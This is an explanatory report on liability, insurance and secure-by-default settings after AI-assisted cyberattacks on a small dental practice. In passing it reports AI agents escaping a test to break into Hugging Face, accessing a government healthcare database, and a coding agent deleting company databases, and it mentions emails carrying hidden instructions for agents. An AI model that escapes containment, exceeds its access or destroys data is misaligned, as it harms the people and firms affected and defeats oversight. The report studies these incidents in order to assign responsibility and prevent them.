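Under the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), a product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that the public is entitled to expect. Judges have to consider how people will foreseeably use it, which security requirements apply to it and, if its whole purpose is to prevent damage, as a firewall's is, whether it failed at that purpose. According to the recitals, the explanatory notes at the start of the directive, a security flaw can make a product defective, and warnings can't make an unsafe product safe. A maker can also be liable for failing to supply security updates while it still controls the product.

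The causal link is harder to prove, because the maker usually holds the evidence. If the patient's claim is plausible, the court can order the maker to disclose it, and if the maker doesn't, the court presumes that the firewall was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the firewall violated a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. If proof remains excessively difficult for technical reasons, the patient needs to show only that the defect or the causal link is likely. In a case about an AI system, the patient wouldn't have to explain how the system works. The maker can rebut any of these presumptions.

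The maker's liability to the patient stays the same even if a third party's act also contributed to the harm, and the recitals give the example of an attacker who exploits a security flaw. The maker could still argue that the flaw didn't cause the injury, because a dentist chose to prescribe without the record. It would also have a better defense if it had issued an update that the practice hadn't installed.

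### What the practice can claim for itself

The directive gives these rights only to a "natural person", meaning a human being, not a company. It also excludes property used only for professional purposes, data used even partly for professional purposes, and purely financial losses. Suppose the practice is in an EU country and the same attack costs it €60,000.

| Part of the loss | Amount | A company recovers | A self-employed dentist recovers |
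|---|---|---|---|
| Income lost during ten days of closure | €30,000 | Nothing | Nothing |
| Restoring systems and patient records | €18,000 | Nothing | Nothing |
| Replacing ruined computers | €7,000 | Nothing | Perhaps €1,500, for a laptop also used at home |
| Legal advice and letters to patients | €5,000 | Nothing | Nothing |

Even a self-employed dentist would recover at most about 2.5% of the loss, and only if the attack had ruined the laptop rather than just locked its files. The laptop qualifies because the dentist also uses it privately, but a file used both privately and professionally doesn't, because EU lawmakers feared that covering such data would lead to too many lawsuits.

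The same limit applies if the practice's own AI agent causes the loss. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that a company selling an agent under its own brand will be liable without fault for harm to people, but not for lost money.

Businesses can protect themselves through contracts and insurance, which is an argument for excluding them from claiming under the directive. The argument is convincing for a hospital group but less so for a twelve-person practice, which the directive treats the same way. The British rule on bank refunds, whatever its faults, protects the smallest firms. The directive also bars manufacturers from limiting their liability by contract, but only toward people with claims under it, so it does not stop AI vendors from capping damages for the practice's business losses.

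### Who else might pay the €60,000

The directive doesn't replace other national laws, so the practice can still sue for breach of contract or for negligence.

The company whose AI model the criminal used is a poor target for a claim. The practice has no contract with it and probably doesn't know which company it is. National laws also differ on purely financial losses. French law allows a claim if someone's fault caused the loss, while German law usually allows one only if there is a contract.

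Even the injured patient, who can use the directive, would struggle to win a claim against the model provider. The EU treats AI systems as products and their developers as manufacturers, but a model that wrote working attack code did what its user asked. The patient would have to argue that the public is entitled to expect the model to refuse, and no court has yet decided that question. The directive's recitals cover predictable misuse, but their examples are inattentive machine operators and children, not criminals.

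The firewall's maker is easier to identify, and experts can examine the device. But the practice probably bought the firewall from its IT contractor or a reseller, so the practice may have no contract with the maker. If the criminal guessed a weak password, the maker will also blame whoever chose it.

The IT firm may be the best target for a lawsuit. If its contract promised monthly updates and the firewall had gone a year without one, the practice has a fairly simple claim for breach of contract. If the contract covered only a help desk, the practice has little to sue over. The firm may also be unable to pay. If an attack through the firm hit all of its 300 clients and each lost €60,000, the claims would total €18 million.

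The practice's insurer is the most likely to pay. If the practice has a cyber policy that covers the whole loss above a €5,000 deductible, it would get €55,000. The insurer could then take over the practice's claims against the other companies, but it would face the same obstacles as the practice.

Meanwhile, the patients could sue the practice. The directive doesn't cover leaks of personal data, which come under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. That law lets people claim compensation, including for distress, from an organization that broke the rules on protecting their data. If 3,000 patients each won €100, the practice would owe €300,000, five times its own loss. It could defend itself by proving that its security was appropriate, but it would need records to do so.

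### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In 2022, the European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive, which might have been more useful to the practice. It covered claims by any kind of victim, including companies. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*, the proposal would have let courts request evidence from AI providers and presume a causal link under certain conditions. The practice would still have had to show that the provider was at fault.

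The European Parliament's internal market committee called the proposal premature and unnecessary, according to the Parliament's *AI liability directive*. The Commission formally withdrew it in October 2025. The Commission saw no prospect of agreement and said it would consider a revised proposal or another approach, according to EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025).

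Break-ins by AI agents in the summer of 2026 revived the idea of AI liability rules. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, describes an October debate in which Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new rules and the center-right opposed them. Most of the concern was over AI companies' own agents. A law limited to those agents would not help a small business that a criminal had attacked.

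### Obstacles in American law

An American practice would face the economic loss rule, which in most states prevents a business from suing over a defective product outside its contract if its only loss is financial. If the firewall overheated and burned down the building, the owner could sue the maker for the building. If the same firewall let in a criminal who closed the practice for ten days, the practice could usually seek its lost income only under the contract. States recognize different exceptions, and courts have disagreed about whether lost data counts as damaged property.

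A small business probably won't recover much under its contract with the seller. The Uniform Commercial Code lets sellers of goods disclaim implied promises of quality in prominent wording, and exclude indirect losses such as lost profits unless the exclusion is unconscionable. An exclusion is presumed unconscionable when it covers injuries from consumer goods, but not when it covers a business's financial losses.

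A defendant can also argue that the criminal's act, rather than its own carelessness, caused the harm. This argument is weak if the defendant should have foreseen the crime. A firewall maker would struggle to argue that intrusions are unforeseeable, because its product is meant to prevent them. An AI company has a better argument, because most people use its model for other things, but its own published warnings about criminal misuse would count against it. 정 (2026), in *美, 해킹 등 AI 사고 소송 활발...사전 예측 여부 관건*, summarizes a New York Times report in which legal experts expected foreseeability to be central to negligence claims over AI. In lawsuits over chatbots, AI companies have also relied on free-speech rights and on Section 230, a law that shields online platforms from liability for what their users post. It is unclear how far either defense extends to an AI agent that breaks into computers.

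The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law, offers no way around these obstacles. It allows some lawsuits against hackers, but not over negligently designed software or hardware, as InternetUA's *Компанії сперечаються, хто має платити за збитки від AI-атак* (2026) also notes.

Surnow adds that no court held the software company SolarWinds liable for the attack that spread through its product in 2020. Lawsuits more often target the organization that the criminals broke into, as when Equifax and Change Healthcare were sued after large data breaches.

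### Lawsuits and bills in late 2026

Two lawsuits from the autumn test whether AI companies are responsible for what their agents do. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a public interest law group, sued OpenAI in California on September 29. LASST alleges that OpenAI employees or officers either knew what the agents were doing or were willfully blind to it (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). It argues that OpenAI had turned off the agents' cyber safeguards and given them tasks that they couldn't solve as intended.

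In November, four advocacy groups sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and two SpaceX companies under the same California law against unfair competition. Their complaint, Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), also cites unauthorized access to an Australian government healthcare database.

Neither lawsuit would pay a dentist anything, because both seek court orders to change the companies' behavior, not damages. Both also concern agents that acted without a criminal's instructions. A 2025 California law prevents defendants from escaping liability by arguing that an AI acted on its own, but a provider could still blame the criminal who used its model. The law is unsettled even for autonomous agents, and *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Anthropic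 itself has warned about this uncertainty.

Three proposals in Congress would change the rules, though none had become law when these reports appeared.

- Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, want developers and operators of AI agents to face civil and criminal liability for hacking incidents, as Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, reports. A dental practice that runs an AI agent might count as an operator, depending on the definition. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) notes that Hawley's position conflicts with that of much of his party and the White House.
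- Representative Lori Trahan has proposed the CLAIM Act, which would remove some of the obstacles to lawsuits by third parties against AI developers, according to Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. This is the most relevant of the three for the practice, which has no contract with the provider of the criminal's model. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes it as draft legislation.
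- A Senate draft would give AI companies a duty of care and override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. A duty of care could help victims prove negligence, but the override might remove protections that some states have already passed.

### Laws that protect small firms from their own customers

American lawyers now bring class actions against small and midsize businesses even when a breach affected relatively few people, according to Workplace Privacy Report's *Texas Enacts Liability Shield from Punitive Damages for Certain Small Businesses* (2025). Some states have responded with safe harbors, which reduce the liability of businesses that had reasonable security. These laws don't help a practice recover its own losses, but they can reduce what it owes its patients.

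The Texas Legislature's *Cybersecurity Program* (2025), a law for businesses with fewer than 250 employees, protects a business from exemplary damages if it had a suitable security program at the time of the breach. Courts award these damages to punish a defendant rather than compensate a victim. A business with fewer than 20 employees needs only simplified measures, such as password policies and staff training. One with 20 to 99 has to meet a recognized basic set of controls, and one with 100 to 249 has to follow a full industry framework.

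Suppose a Texas practice would otherwise owe its patients $20,000 in compensation and $40,000 in exemplary damages, which are meant as punishment. The safe harbor would remove the $40,000, but the practice would still owe the $20,000 and its lawyer's bill. The benefit may be smaller than this example suggests, because Texas courts award exemplary damages only for serious misconduct, such as fraud or gross negligence. A practice with a genuine security program would seldom have to pay them anyway.

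The simplified measures may not be enough for a dentist, either, because the law refers separately to federal health privacy rules for businesses subject to them, as most American dental practices are. The law firm Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Texas Provides Small Businesses with Limited Immunity for Some Data Breaches* argues that the law does little to change the risk for businesses because it is narrow and ambiguous. One ambiguity it cites is whether a company that only sells in Texas is "in" the state. Ohio's older law offers more protection, because a business can use a qualifying program as a defense against the negligence claim itself.

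### AI exclusions in insurance policies

The practice is most likely to get money from its insurance, so an exclusion for AI could cost it more than all these lawsuits are likely to bring in. For now, insurers treat AI-assisted attacks as events that existing cyber policies may cover, including the costs of response, data recovery and lost business, according to InternetUA. They are also clarifying how those policies apply to AI.

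Some of the new exclusions are in other kinds of policy. Verisk, whose standard wordings many American insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. General liability insurance covers claims by other people over injuries or damaged property. Such an exclusion could leave the practice without cover if its AI assistant gave a patient harmful advice, but it wouldn't normally affect a ransomware claim under a separate cyber policy.

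Small policyholders have particular reason to worry about standard exclusions, because they buy standard policies and can't negotiate the wording. It isn't known how many of their policies contain such an exclusion.

An exclusion for any loss involving AI would be worse, because it could apply even when only the criminal used AI. But an insurer normally has to prove that an exclusion applies, and attackers seldom leave evidence of AI on a victim's computers. The insurer could much more easily prove that the practice's own agent had caused a loss.

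Cyber policies may not cover losses that no criminal caused. *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (Salangsang, 2026) describes how an AI coding agent deleted databases at the company PocketOS Software in April. If a policy pays only for unauthorized access, an insurer could argue that it doesn't cover damage by an agent that had permission to use the database. An insurance lawyer in *When AI quietly breaks things, who pays?* (Zorz, 2026) points to other gaps, such as outages at an AI vendor and models that fail gradually. Before renewing its policy, the practice should ask whether it covers mistakes by the practice's own AI agent, and whether any exclusion applies to AI used by a criminal.

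### When liability would prevent attacks

Holding a company liable for an attack can compensate the victim, but it prevents attacks only if the company can help stop them at a reasonable cost. The victim must also be able to prove the claim, and the company must be able to pay it.

| Party | Can it prevent the attack cheaply? | Can the victim prove its role? | Can it pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider of a hosted AI model | Sometimes, if the requests are clearly criminal | Rarely, because the provider and the criminal hold the evidence | Usually, if it is a large company |
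| Developer of an open-weight model | Mainly before release | Rarely, because the criminal runs the model privately | Perhaps, but it may have no assets in the victim's country |
| Firewall maker | Often, by fixing flaws and changing settings | Often, because experts can examine the device | Usually |
| IT firm | Often, through updates and login rules | Often, from its contract and records | Not if many clients suffer at once |

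By this test, the firewall maker and the IT firm are better candidates for liability than either kind of AI company. The hardest part of a claim against a model provider is showing that its refusal would have prevented or reduced the loss.

Suppose criminals use one provider's model in attacks on 100 practices, each of which loses €60,000. If the provider had refused to help, 20 of the attacks wouldn't have happened, and in the other 80 the criminals would have used a different model. Nobody can tell which attacks belong to which group.

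If each practice has to prove that refusal would probably have saved it, all 100 lose in court, because the chance is only 20%. The provider pays nothing, although it could have prevented €1.2 million in losses. If the court instead presumes a causal link and the provider can't rebut it, the provider pays the full €6 million, five times the harm it could have prevented. The provider would have the right incentive if it paid each practice 20% of its loss, or €12,000, but courts rarely divide damages this way, and nobody knows the real percentage.

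A claim against an AI provider is harder to prove when the attacker used several models. The attacker who broke into 600 firewalls used at least two AI services. If each provider can say that the other would have helped anyway, neither is liable, even if the attack would have been impossible without AI.

Open-weight models weaken the case further. If liability applied only to hosted models, more criminals would switch to models they can run themselves, which are only months behind the best closed ones in cyber attacks. In the example, if the hosted provider's refusal prevented five attacks instead of 20, the justified payment would fall to €300,000. Holding the open-weight developer liable would encourage better testing before release, but the developer can't withdraw copies that criminals already have. The EU's directive also exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial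 activity, and lawyers could dispute whether the exemption covers a company that gives away a model to promote its paid services.

### The dispute over making AI companies pay

Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green member of the European Parliament, compares AI to a phone charger. If a charger explodes in your house, she argues, nobody calls it innovative, and the manufacturer pays. The comparison works for an AI agent that breaks into a company by mistake, but less well for a model that a criminal uses to cause damage deliberately, because the charger hurts people during ordinary use.

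In *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (Tucker, 2026), Jack Nelson, a security executive and lawyer at the software company Ivanti, argues that a tiger's owner who doesn't lock the cage is responsible for what the tiger does, even without intending it. He hesitates to call AI models unlocked tigers, but his analogy emphasizes what the company knew and which precautions it took. That emphasis also makes sense for criminal misuse, because a provider that ignored obvious warnings would be liable, while one with good safeguards wouldn't.

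InternetUA reports that at a conference in December, a Google representative compared AI companies to computer makers, which don't pay for crimes people commit with their machines. The comparison fits open-weight models much better than hosted ones, because the provider of a hosted model receives every request, while a computer maker can't see what its customers do after the sale.

Surnow thinks liability would lead to more secure software, but she suggests that liability for AI misuse is harder to justify until the government has regulated who may have the models. She draws the analogy from gun makers, whom American law generally protects from lawsuits over shootings unless they knowingly broke the rules on sales.

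The AI Act relies mainly on regulators and fines, which don't compensate victims. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish center-right member of the European Parliament, says the Act already gives Europe a full rulebook. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, an AI governance nonprofit, describes lawmakers' concern that neither people nor European businesses are fully protected when large AI companies' experiments cause harm (Jahangir 2026, *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*).

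Some in the industry accept part of the argument. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's NCSC, wants more detail. His *Ancient Babylon, AI, and Cyber Security* (2026) asks the leading AI companies to propose a realistic system of legal accountability for their agents instead of writing letters that call on others to act. But Martin treats malicious hackers' use of AI as a separate question, and that question matters more to the practice.

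Liability could also make it harder for small organizations to get defensive tools. A provider that had to pay for every misuse would probably refuse more security work, and a small IT contractor would find it harder to prove its good intentions than a large security company would. Surnow notes that prominent security researchers already complain that safeguards have made the public models nearly useless to them. One answer is to make providers liable only if they neglect specified precautions, such as checking the identity of users who ask for attack tools. Lam's economic model similarly combines a minimum standard with partial liability.

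Januschewsky, who is about to test an email app built with Claude Code, argues that the new product liability rules matter more than the AI Act for small businesses that make software. Under them, a one-person company can now be liable without fault to anyone its program injures, and can't exclude that liability in its terms.

Under the directive, a larger manufacturer that builds a small company's software into its own product can agree not to pass claims back to that company. This doesn't protect a small company that sells directly to users, such as the supplier of the practice's records software, though a program that organizes appointments is unlikely to injure anyone. Its most likely failure is to expose a few thousand practices to a break-in. The directive doesn't cover the practices' business losses, so it gives the supplier no reason to spend more on security to prevent them. Minimum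 security requirements, such as those in the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, would apply to the supplier without any of the practices having to sue.

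## Security settings that are on from the start

A secure default is a protective setting that is already on when a customer receives a product. It protects the dental practice even if the manager doesn't know it exists, and nobody has to sue. Governments more often rely on advice, which is cheap to publish but leaves every small organization with a list of tasks to carry out.

### A short guide and two days of work

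The Australian Signals Directorate's *Defending against AI-enabled cyber attacks* (2026) recommends six actions for small businesses. The hours below are rough estimates for the dental practice.

| Recommended action | What the practice would do | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Share the guide with staff | Twelve people read it for ten minutes each | 2 |
| Turn off unneeded websites and features | The manager and the web designer go through the site and an old booking page | 2 |
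| Turn on automatic updates | Someone checks 20 computers, tablets and phones | 2 |
| Review the companies that hold customer data | The manager questions five suppliers for 90 minutes each | 7.5 |
| Check any software the business develops | Nothing, because it develops none | 0 |
| Make someone responsible for the websites' security and ask them four questions | The manager calls the web designer | 1 |

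That comes to 14.5 hours, or about two working days. Half of it goes on questioning suppliers, whose answers the manager can't easily judge. The manager also can't easily judge the web designer's answers to the four questions about the website: whether its software still gets updates, how quickly someone installs them, whether unneeded features are off, and how fast the designer would notice and repair a break-in.

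The guide concentrates on software flaws, especially in websites, because AI helps attackers find them quickly. It doesn't mention multi-factor authentication or firewalls, so a practice that did everything on the list could still have an open management page and a weak password, the weaknesses that let one attacker into 600 firewalls. A longer guide would cover more, but fewer managers would finish it.

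Many small businesses never see such advice. In DSIT's survey, 1% of businesses named the NCSC as a source, but this understates its reach because interviewers mostly asked by phone without offering a list. When they read out the names of government campaigns and guides, 58% of businesses recognized at least one. Of those, 38% (about 22% of all businesses) had changed something as a result, and 46% had done nothing, up from 39% a year earlier.

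### What happened when Microsoft changed the setting

Microsoft spent years trying to persuade organizations to use multi-factor authentication on their work accounts, but figures it published in November 2023 show that this had little effect.

| Period | What Microsoft did | Share of active users with multi-factor authentication |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 2017 | Promoted it | 0.7% |
| 2018–2019 | Made it free for every customer | 1.8% |
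| From late 2019 | Turned it on for new customers | More than 25% |
| From 2022 | Began turning it on for existing customers | Just over 37% by late 2023 |

Making multi-factor authentication free increased its use by 1.1 percentage points in a year. At that rate, it would have taken about 90 years to reach everyone. Microsoft attributes part of the later increase to changes in work during the pandemic rather than to the new setting. But by 2023, organizations using the defaults accounted for more than half of all multi-factor use, or at least 18 of the 37 percentage points.

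Microsoft calls the package "security defaults". Alex Weinert, then its director of identity security, explained the reason for it: many companies have no security experts, and often no IT team at all. Weinert (2022), in *Raising the Baseline Security for all Organizations in the World*, describes the rollout to existing customers. At the dental practice, it would have gone like this:

1. Microsoft emails the practice's administrator, who then sees a prompt when logging in.
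2. The administrator can accept, wait up to 14 days or opt out. If the administrator does nothing, the defaults come on.
3. Everyone at the practice has 14 days to set up an app on their phone that confirms logins.
4. From then on, administrators have to confirm every login. Other staff confirm only when something calls for it, such as a new device or an unusual location.
5. Old email programs that can't handle a second factor stop working.

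Microsoft later tightened the registration rule so that staff could no longer put off setting up the second factor (Gupta, 2024, *Update to security defaults*).

More than 80% of Microsoft's new customers left the default security settings on, as did more than 94% of the existing customers that had received them by late 2023. By comparison, only 22% of British businesses changed anything after seeing government advice. The Microsoft and British figures measure different things, and Microsoft started with the existing customers least likely to have trouble. Even so, better-written advice probably wouldn't close a gap this large.

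### How many break-ins the defaults prevent

Microsoft says that organizations with security defaults suffer 80% fewer compromises, but it has described the comparison group in three ways. Weinert compared these organizations with all of Microsoft's business customers. In its November 2023 figures, Microsoft compared them with customers without the defaults. Microsoft's *3 priorities for adopting proactive identity and access security in 2025* compares them with "unprotected tenants" (a tenant is one customer's set of accounts).

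The same percentage is unlikely to be right for all three. If half of all customers had the defaults and suffered 80% less than the overall average, they would suffer 89% less than the other half.

Differences in size may matter more, because the customers with defaults are often small and Microsoft doesn't say whether it adjusted for that. If every account were equally likely to be taken over, an organization with 12 accounts would have 80% fewer compromises than one with 60, whatever its settings.

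This objection applies less to Microsoft's personal accounts. In 2013 the company began requiring a second way to verify every personal account, and account hacking fell by more than 80%. Other improvements may have contributed, but the drop can't be explained by security-conscious customers opting in, because the requirement applied to everyone.

*Making you safer with 2SV* (Kim, 2022) reports that Google also enrolled users automatically, turning on two-step login for more than 150 million people, and that compromises among them fell by 50%. This sounds like a before-and-after comparison of the same people, but SC Magazine read it as comparing enrolled accounts with unenrolled ones. If so, the enrolled users may have been safer to begin with, because Google started with accounts that were already correctly configured, according to the technology site Neowin. For example, these users had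 probably given Google a working phone number, which someone with a neglected account might not have done.

### The 99% study

Meyer, Burt and colleagues at Microsoft (2023) produced the most detailed estimate of how well multi-factor authentication protects work accounts. In *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?*, they studied accounts that had shown suspicious activity between April and September 2022.

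Microsoft couldn't simply count the compromised accounts, because victims often change their password and tell nobody. It also couldn't have specialists check every suspicious account. Meyer and colleagues therefore used a method that epidemiologists use for underreported conditions such as drug use. They took the number of compromises that specialists had confirmed and divided it by an estimate of the share of all compromises that this number represented:

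estimated compromises = confirmed compromises ÷ share that the confirmed cases represent

| | With multi-factor authentication | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed compromises | 1,525 | 15,195 |
| Share they represent | 2.2%–3.0% | 0.18%–0.26% |
| Estimated compromises | 59,414 | 7,085,925 |
| Share of accounts compromised | 0.0079% | 1.0071% |

In the study, the risk was 99.2% lower for accounts with multi-factor authentication. The numbers imply that about 52% of accounts had it, which is hard to reconcile with the 37% that Microsoft reported a year later. The study may have counted accounts where it was set up, whether or not people used it. Using 37% instead would lower the reduction only to 98.6%.

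Selection is a more serious concern. The study didn't assign accounts at random or adjust for who adopts a second factor. An organization that turns it on may also choose better passwords and close old accounts. Suppose that, for such reasons, accounts without it would be ten times as likely to be compromised even if the second factor did nothing. Multi-factor authentication would then reduce the risk by 92% rather than 99%, which is still a large effect.

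In a separate test, Meyer and colleagues found 7,861 protected accounts where an attacker tried to log in with the correct password. The second factor stopped 98.6% of these attempts. Good passwords can't explain that result, because the attackers already had the passwords. Codes sent by text message failed in 1.66% of cases and Microsoft's app in about 1%.

### Criminals who get past the second factor

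The study's data are from 2022. Tycoon 2FA, a criminal service that appeared in 2023, sells a way around most second factors. It emails a link to a copy of the Microsoft or Google login page. The copy passes whatever the victim types, including the one-time code, to the real service. The real service then issues a session token, the data that keeps a person logged in, and the criminal captures it. Whoever holds the token doesn't need the password or the code.

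By mid-2025, Tycoon 2FA accounted for about 62% of the phishing attempts that Microsoft blocked. Microsoft's *Defending the gates* (2026) estimates that Tycoon 2FA had 96,000 victims, with health and education organizations hit hardest. In New York alone, at least two hospitals and six municipal schools faced attempted or successful break-ins.

On March 4, 2026, Microsoft, Europol and others seized 330 internet domains belonging to the phishing service Tycoon2FA. The service survived, according to CrowdStrike's *Tycoon2FA Phishing-as-a-Service Platform Persists Following Takedown*. Another kit, Kali365, appeared in April. The FBI's *Kali365 Phishing-as-a-Service Kit Hijacks Microsoft 365 Access Tokens* (2026) warns that it gets tokens without intercepting the victim's login details and helps criminals with less technical skill.

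In 2025, 59% of the taken-over accounts in Proofpoint's *Disruption targets Tycoon 2FA, popular AiTM PhaaS* had multi-factor authentication. Weinert had put the share of hacked accounts without it at more than 99.9% only three years earlier. The 59% might suggest that the second factor has become useless, but its meaning depends on how many accounts had one. Proofpoint, which sells email security, doesn't give that number. If accounts with and without a second factor were otherwise alike, the possibilities would include these:

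| Share of all accounts with multi-factor authentication | Reduction in risk implied by the 59% |
|---|---|
| 80% | 64% |
| 90% | 84% |
| 95% | 92% |
| 99.5% | 99% |

Proofpoint's customers probably use multi-factor authentication more than most organizations, so a reduction of 80% or 90% is plausible. That would be weaker protection than in 2022 but still far better than a password alone. The Record's *Microsoft warns of a 32% surge in identity hacks* reports that password attacks still made up more than 97% of attacks on accounts in Microsoft's 2025 data. That figure counts attempts, and the rarer methods may succeed more often.

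### Passkeys become the default

Microsoft has responded by changing the default again, this time to passkeys. A passkey replaces the password and the code with a secret key stored on a phone or computer, or in the user's Apple or Google account. It works only with the genuine website, so an attacker gets nothing usable from a copied login page.

On September 1, 2026, Microsoft began giving passkeys to business users who confirmed logins by text message or phone call. It will stop providing those texts and calls on February 1, 2027. Customers that still want them will have to hire a telecom company, according to Microsoft (2026). Everyone else who relied on them will have to set up a passkey before logging in, and organizations won't be able to opt out of the prompts to set one up.

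Microsoft justifies the change partly by citing click rates of up to 54% for AI-enabled phishing and about 12% for ordinary campaigns. The experiment with 101 volunteers produced the same two percentages, so they may not describe real attacks. The case for passkeys doesn't depend on these figures, because a passkey protects against a copied page whether a person or an AI wrote the email.

Criminals have already exploited the change. *Passkey-themed social engineering leads to identity and cloud compromise* (Ramakrishnan, Vaghela and colleagues, 2026), published eight days after the rollout began, described attackers who used passkeys as a pretext to deceive victims, then added their own login method to the victims' accounts so that they could return. Any change to how people log in gives criminals a believable reason to contact them. A practice manager who has heard that passkeys are coming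 may well cooperate with a caller who offers to set one up.

### What firms do when the choice is theirs

In late 2025, 47% of British businesses required two-factor authentication somewhere in their systems, up from 40% a year earlier. The share was 43% among micro businesses and 90% among large ones. DSIT asked businesses which controls they had in place but not who had chosen them, so part of the increase may come from suppliers turning two-factor authentication on.

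The most common control, at 81%, was up-to-date malware protection, which comes with Windows. Someone has to write and carry out a policy of installing security updates within 14 days, and only 34% had one.

Britain also offers a certificate, Cyber Essentials, to organizations that have basic protections in five areas: firewalls, secure settings, updates, access control and malware protection. Only 5% of businesses hold one, up from 3%. The share rose from 5% to 12% among small businesses and from 21% to 35% among large ones. Many more firms could probably qualify, since 24% told DSIT that they had controls in all five areas. A certificate mainly helps a firm prove its security to customers, so a dentist, whose patients are unlikely to ask for proof, has little reason to get one.

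The British government promotes the scheme by citing 92% fewer insurance claims among organizations that have its controls. This is encouraging, but it doesn't separate the effect of the controls from the effect of the kind of organization that adopts them. A firm that prepares for an assessment probably has a competent IT contractor and an owner who takes security seriously, and both would reduce claims even without the scheme. The figure also leaves out the many small firms that have no insurance.

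### Old machines, broken workflows and paid extras

Defaults work worst for customers with old equipment. Suppose the dental practice has a scanner that emails documents through its Microsoft account using an old login method, which the defaults would block. The practice could buy a new scanner, pay someone to find another way to send the documents, or turn the defaults off for everyone, which takes a minute and costs nothing up front.

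Microsoft avoided this disruption at first by leaving out customers that were still using old login software, but that left many of the customers with the weakest technology unprotected. Some can't afford to replace it. A small health and social care business told DSIT's interviewers that it couldn't just find "18 grand" for new computer systems.

Passkeys could cause trouble at a reception desk where four people share one login, because the others can't use a passkey on one receptionist's phone when that person is at lunch. The practice could create separate accounts, which may mean paying for more licenses, or keep a security key (a small device that plugs into the computer) in the desk drawer.

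Price is another limit. Microsoft made basic multi-factor authentication free in 2018, the kind of change that Wendy Nather wanted buyers to demand. But in 2023 only customers on its second premium plan could get its policy for high-risk logins, which requires users to prove their identity again when something looks suspicious. Compromise rates fell by 20.5% among premium customers with policies that Microsoft managed. The practice would have to pay more per user for such a plan, even though customers like it are the least able to spot a suspicious login themselves.

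A default also covers only the product it comes with. Microsoft's settings protect the practice's email accounts but not its firewall. In its latest *Digital Defense Report*, Microsoft (2026) expects attacks on edge devices, which include firewalls, to be among the most significant threats of the coming year.

### The EU's Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, a 2024 regulation, will require manufacturers to deliver products in a secure default configuration. It covers most hardware and software that connects to a network or another device. Where it suits the product, security updates must install automatically unless the customer turns that off. Manufacturers must normally provide free updates for at least five years, and they risk fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide revenue.

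The rules come in stages. Since September 11, 2026, manufacturers have had to report flaws that attackers are actively exploiting, with a first warning within 24 hours. The duty to use secure defaults starts on December 11, 2027. The effect on a dental practice in the EU will vary from one product to the next:

| Product | Does the secure-default duty apply? |
|---|---|
| Firewall sold in 2028 | Yes, and normally with an outside assessment before sale |
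| Firewall sold in 2026 | No, unless the maker substantially changes it after the duty starts |
| Records software installed on the practice's computers | Yes, for a product first sold after the duty starts |
| Records service used only through a browser | Usually not |
| X-ray machine | No, because medical devices have their own rules |
| Free software that volunteers develop | No, if nobody supplies it commercially |
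| Custom-made product | Yes, unless the maker and the business customer agree otherwise |

A firewall that the practice buys in 2026 and keeps for seven years could stay outside the rule until 2033. Cars, aircraft and some marine equipment are also exempt because other EU safety laws cover them.

The Act requires protection against unauthorized access but doesn't list the settings every product must have, so a manufacturer might argue that a strong password unique to each device is enough. A second factor seems the obvious standard for a firewall whose management page can be reached from the internet. Much will depend on the technical standards that explain the law's general wording, and on how strictly national authorities apply them.

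### The American pledge

In May 2024, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) asked software companies to sign its voluntary Secure by Design pledge. Sixty-eight companies signed on the first day, and the total later passed 300. They agreed to work toward seven goals within a year, including measurably wider use of multi-factor authentication and fewer default passwords. CISA could not penalize a company that made no progress.

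Fortinet was one of the first companies to sign the pledge, yet in early 2026 the firewalls in the campaign that AWS described accepted a password alone. Fortinet may still have kept its promise, since the pledge asked companies to increase the use of multi-factor authentication, not to require it on every device, and many of those firewalls may have been old. But owners could not assume from Fortinet's signature that their firewalls required more than a password.

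The pledge also lost its main advocates in April 2025, when Bob Lord and Lauren Zabierek, who had led the Secure by Design work, left CISA during government cuts to the agency's staff. Companies can still keep their promises, but a voluntary program depends on officials to follow up, so the EU's law should be harder to ignore.

### Defaults for AI agents

The dental practice's AI agent needs similar protection against emails with hidden instructions. A vendor could deliver the agent with limits already in place, including some that Reddit users recommended for OpenClaw.

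| Possible default | What it would prevent | What the practice would lose |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can read and draft emails but not send or forward them | Patient records or invoices leaving by email | Automatic replies; someone has to send each draft |
| A person approves any payment to a new or changed account | Most false-invoice fraud through the agent | Some speed when the practice changes suppliers |
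| The agent can't open links or browse the web | Hidden instructions on websites, and some ways of sending data out | Help with tasks such as checking an insurer's website |
| Access to an account expires after 30 days | Forgotten connections that nobody is watching | A few minutes a month to renew it |

The first default takes far more staff time than the payment default. If the agent drafts 40 emails a day and each takes 30 seconds to check, the checks take 20 minutes a day, which may be much of the time the agent was meant to save. If the practice pays 60 invoices a month and only three involve new bank details, the manager has to approve only those three payments, which include nearly every false invoice.

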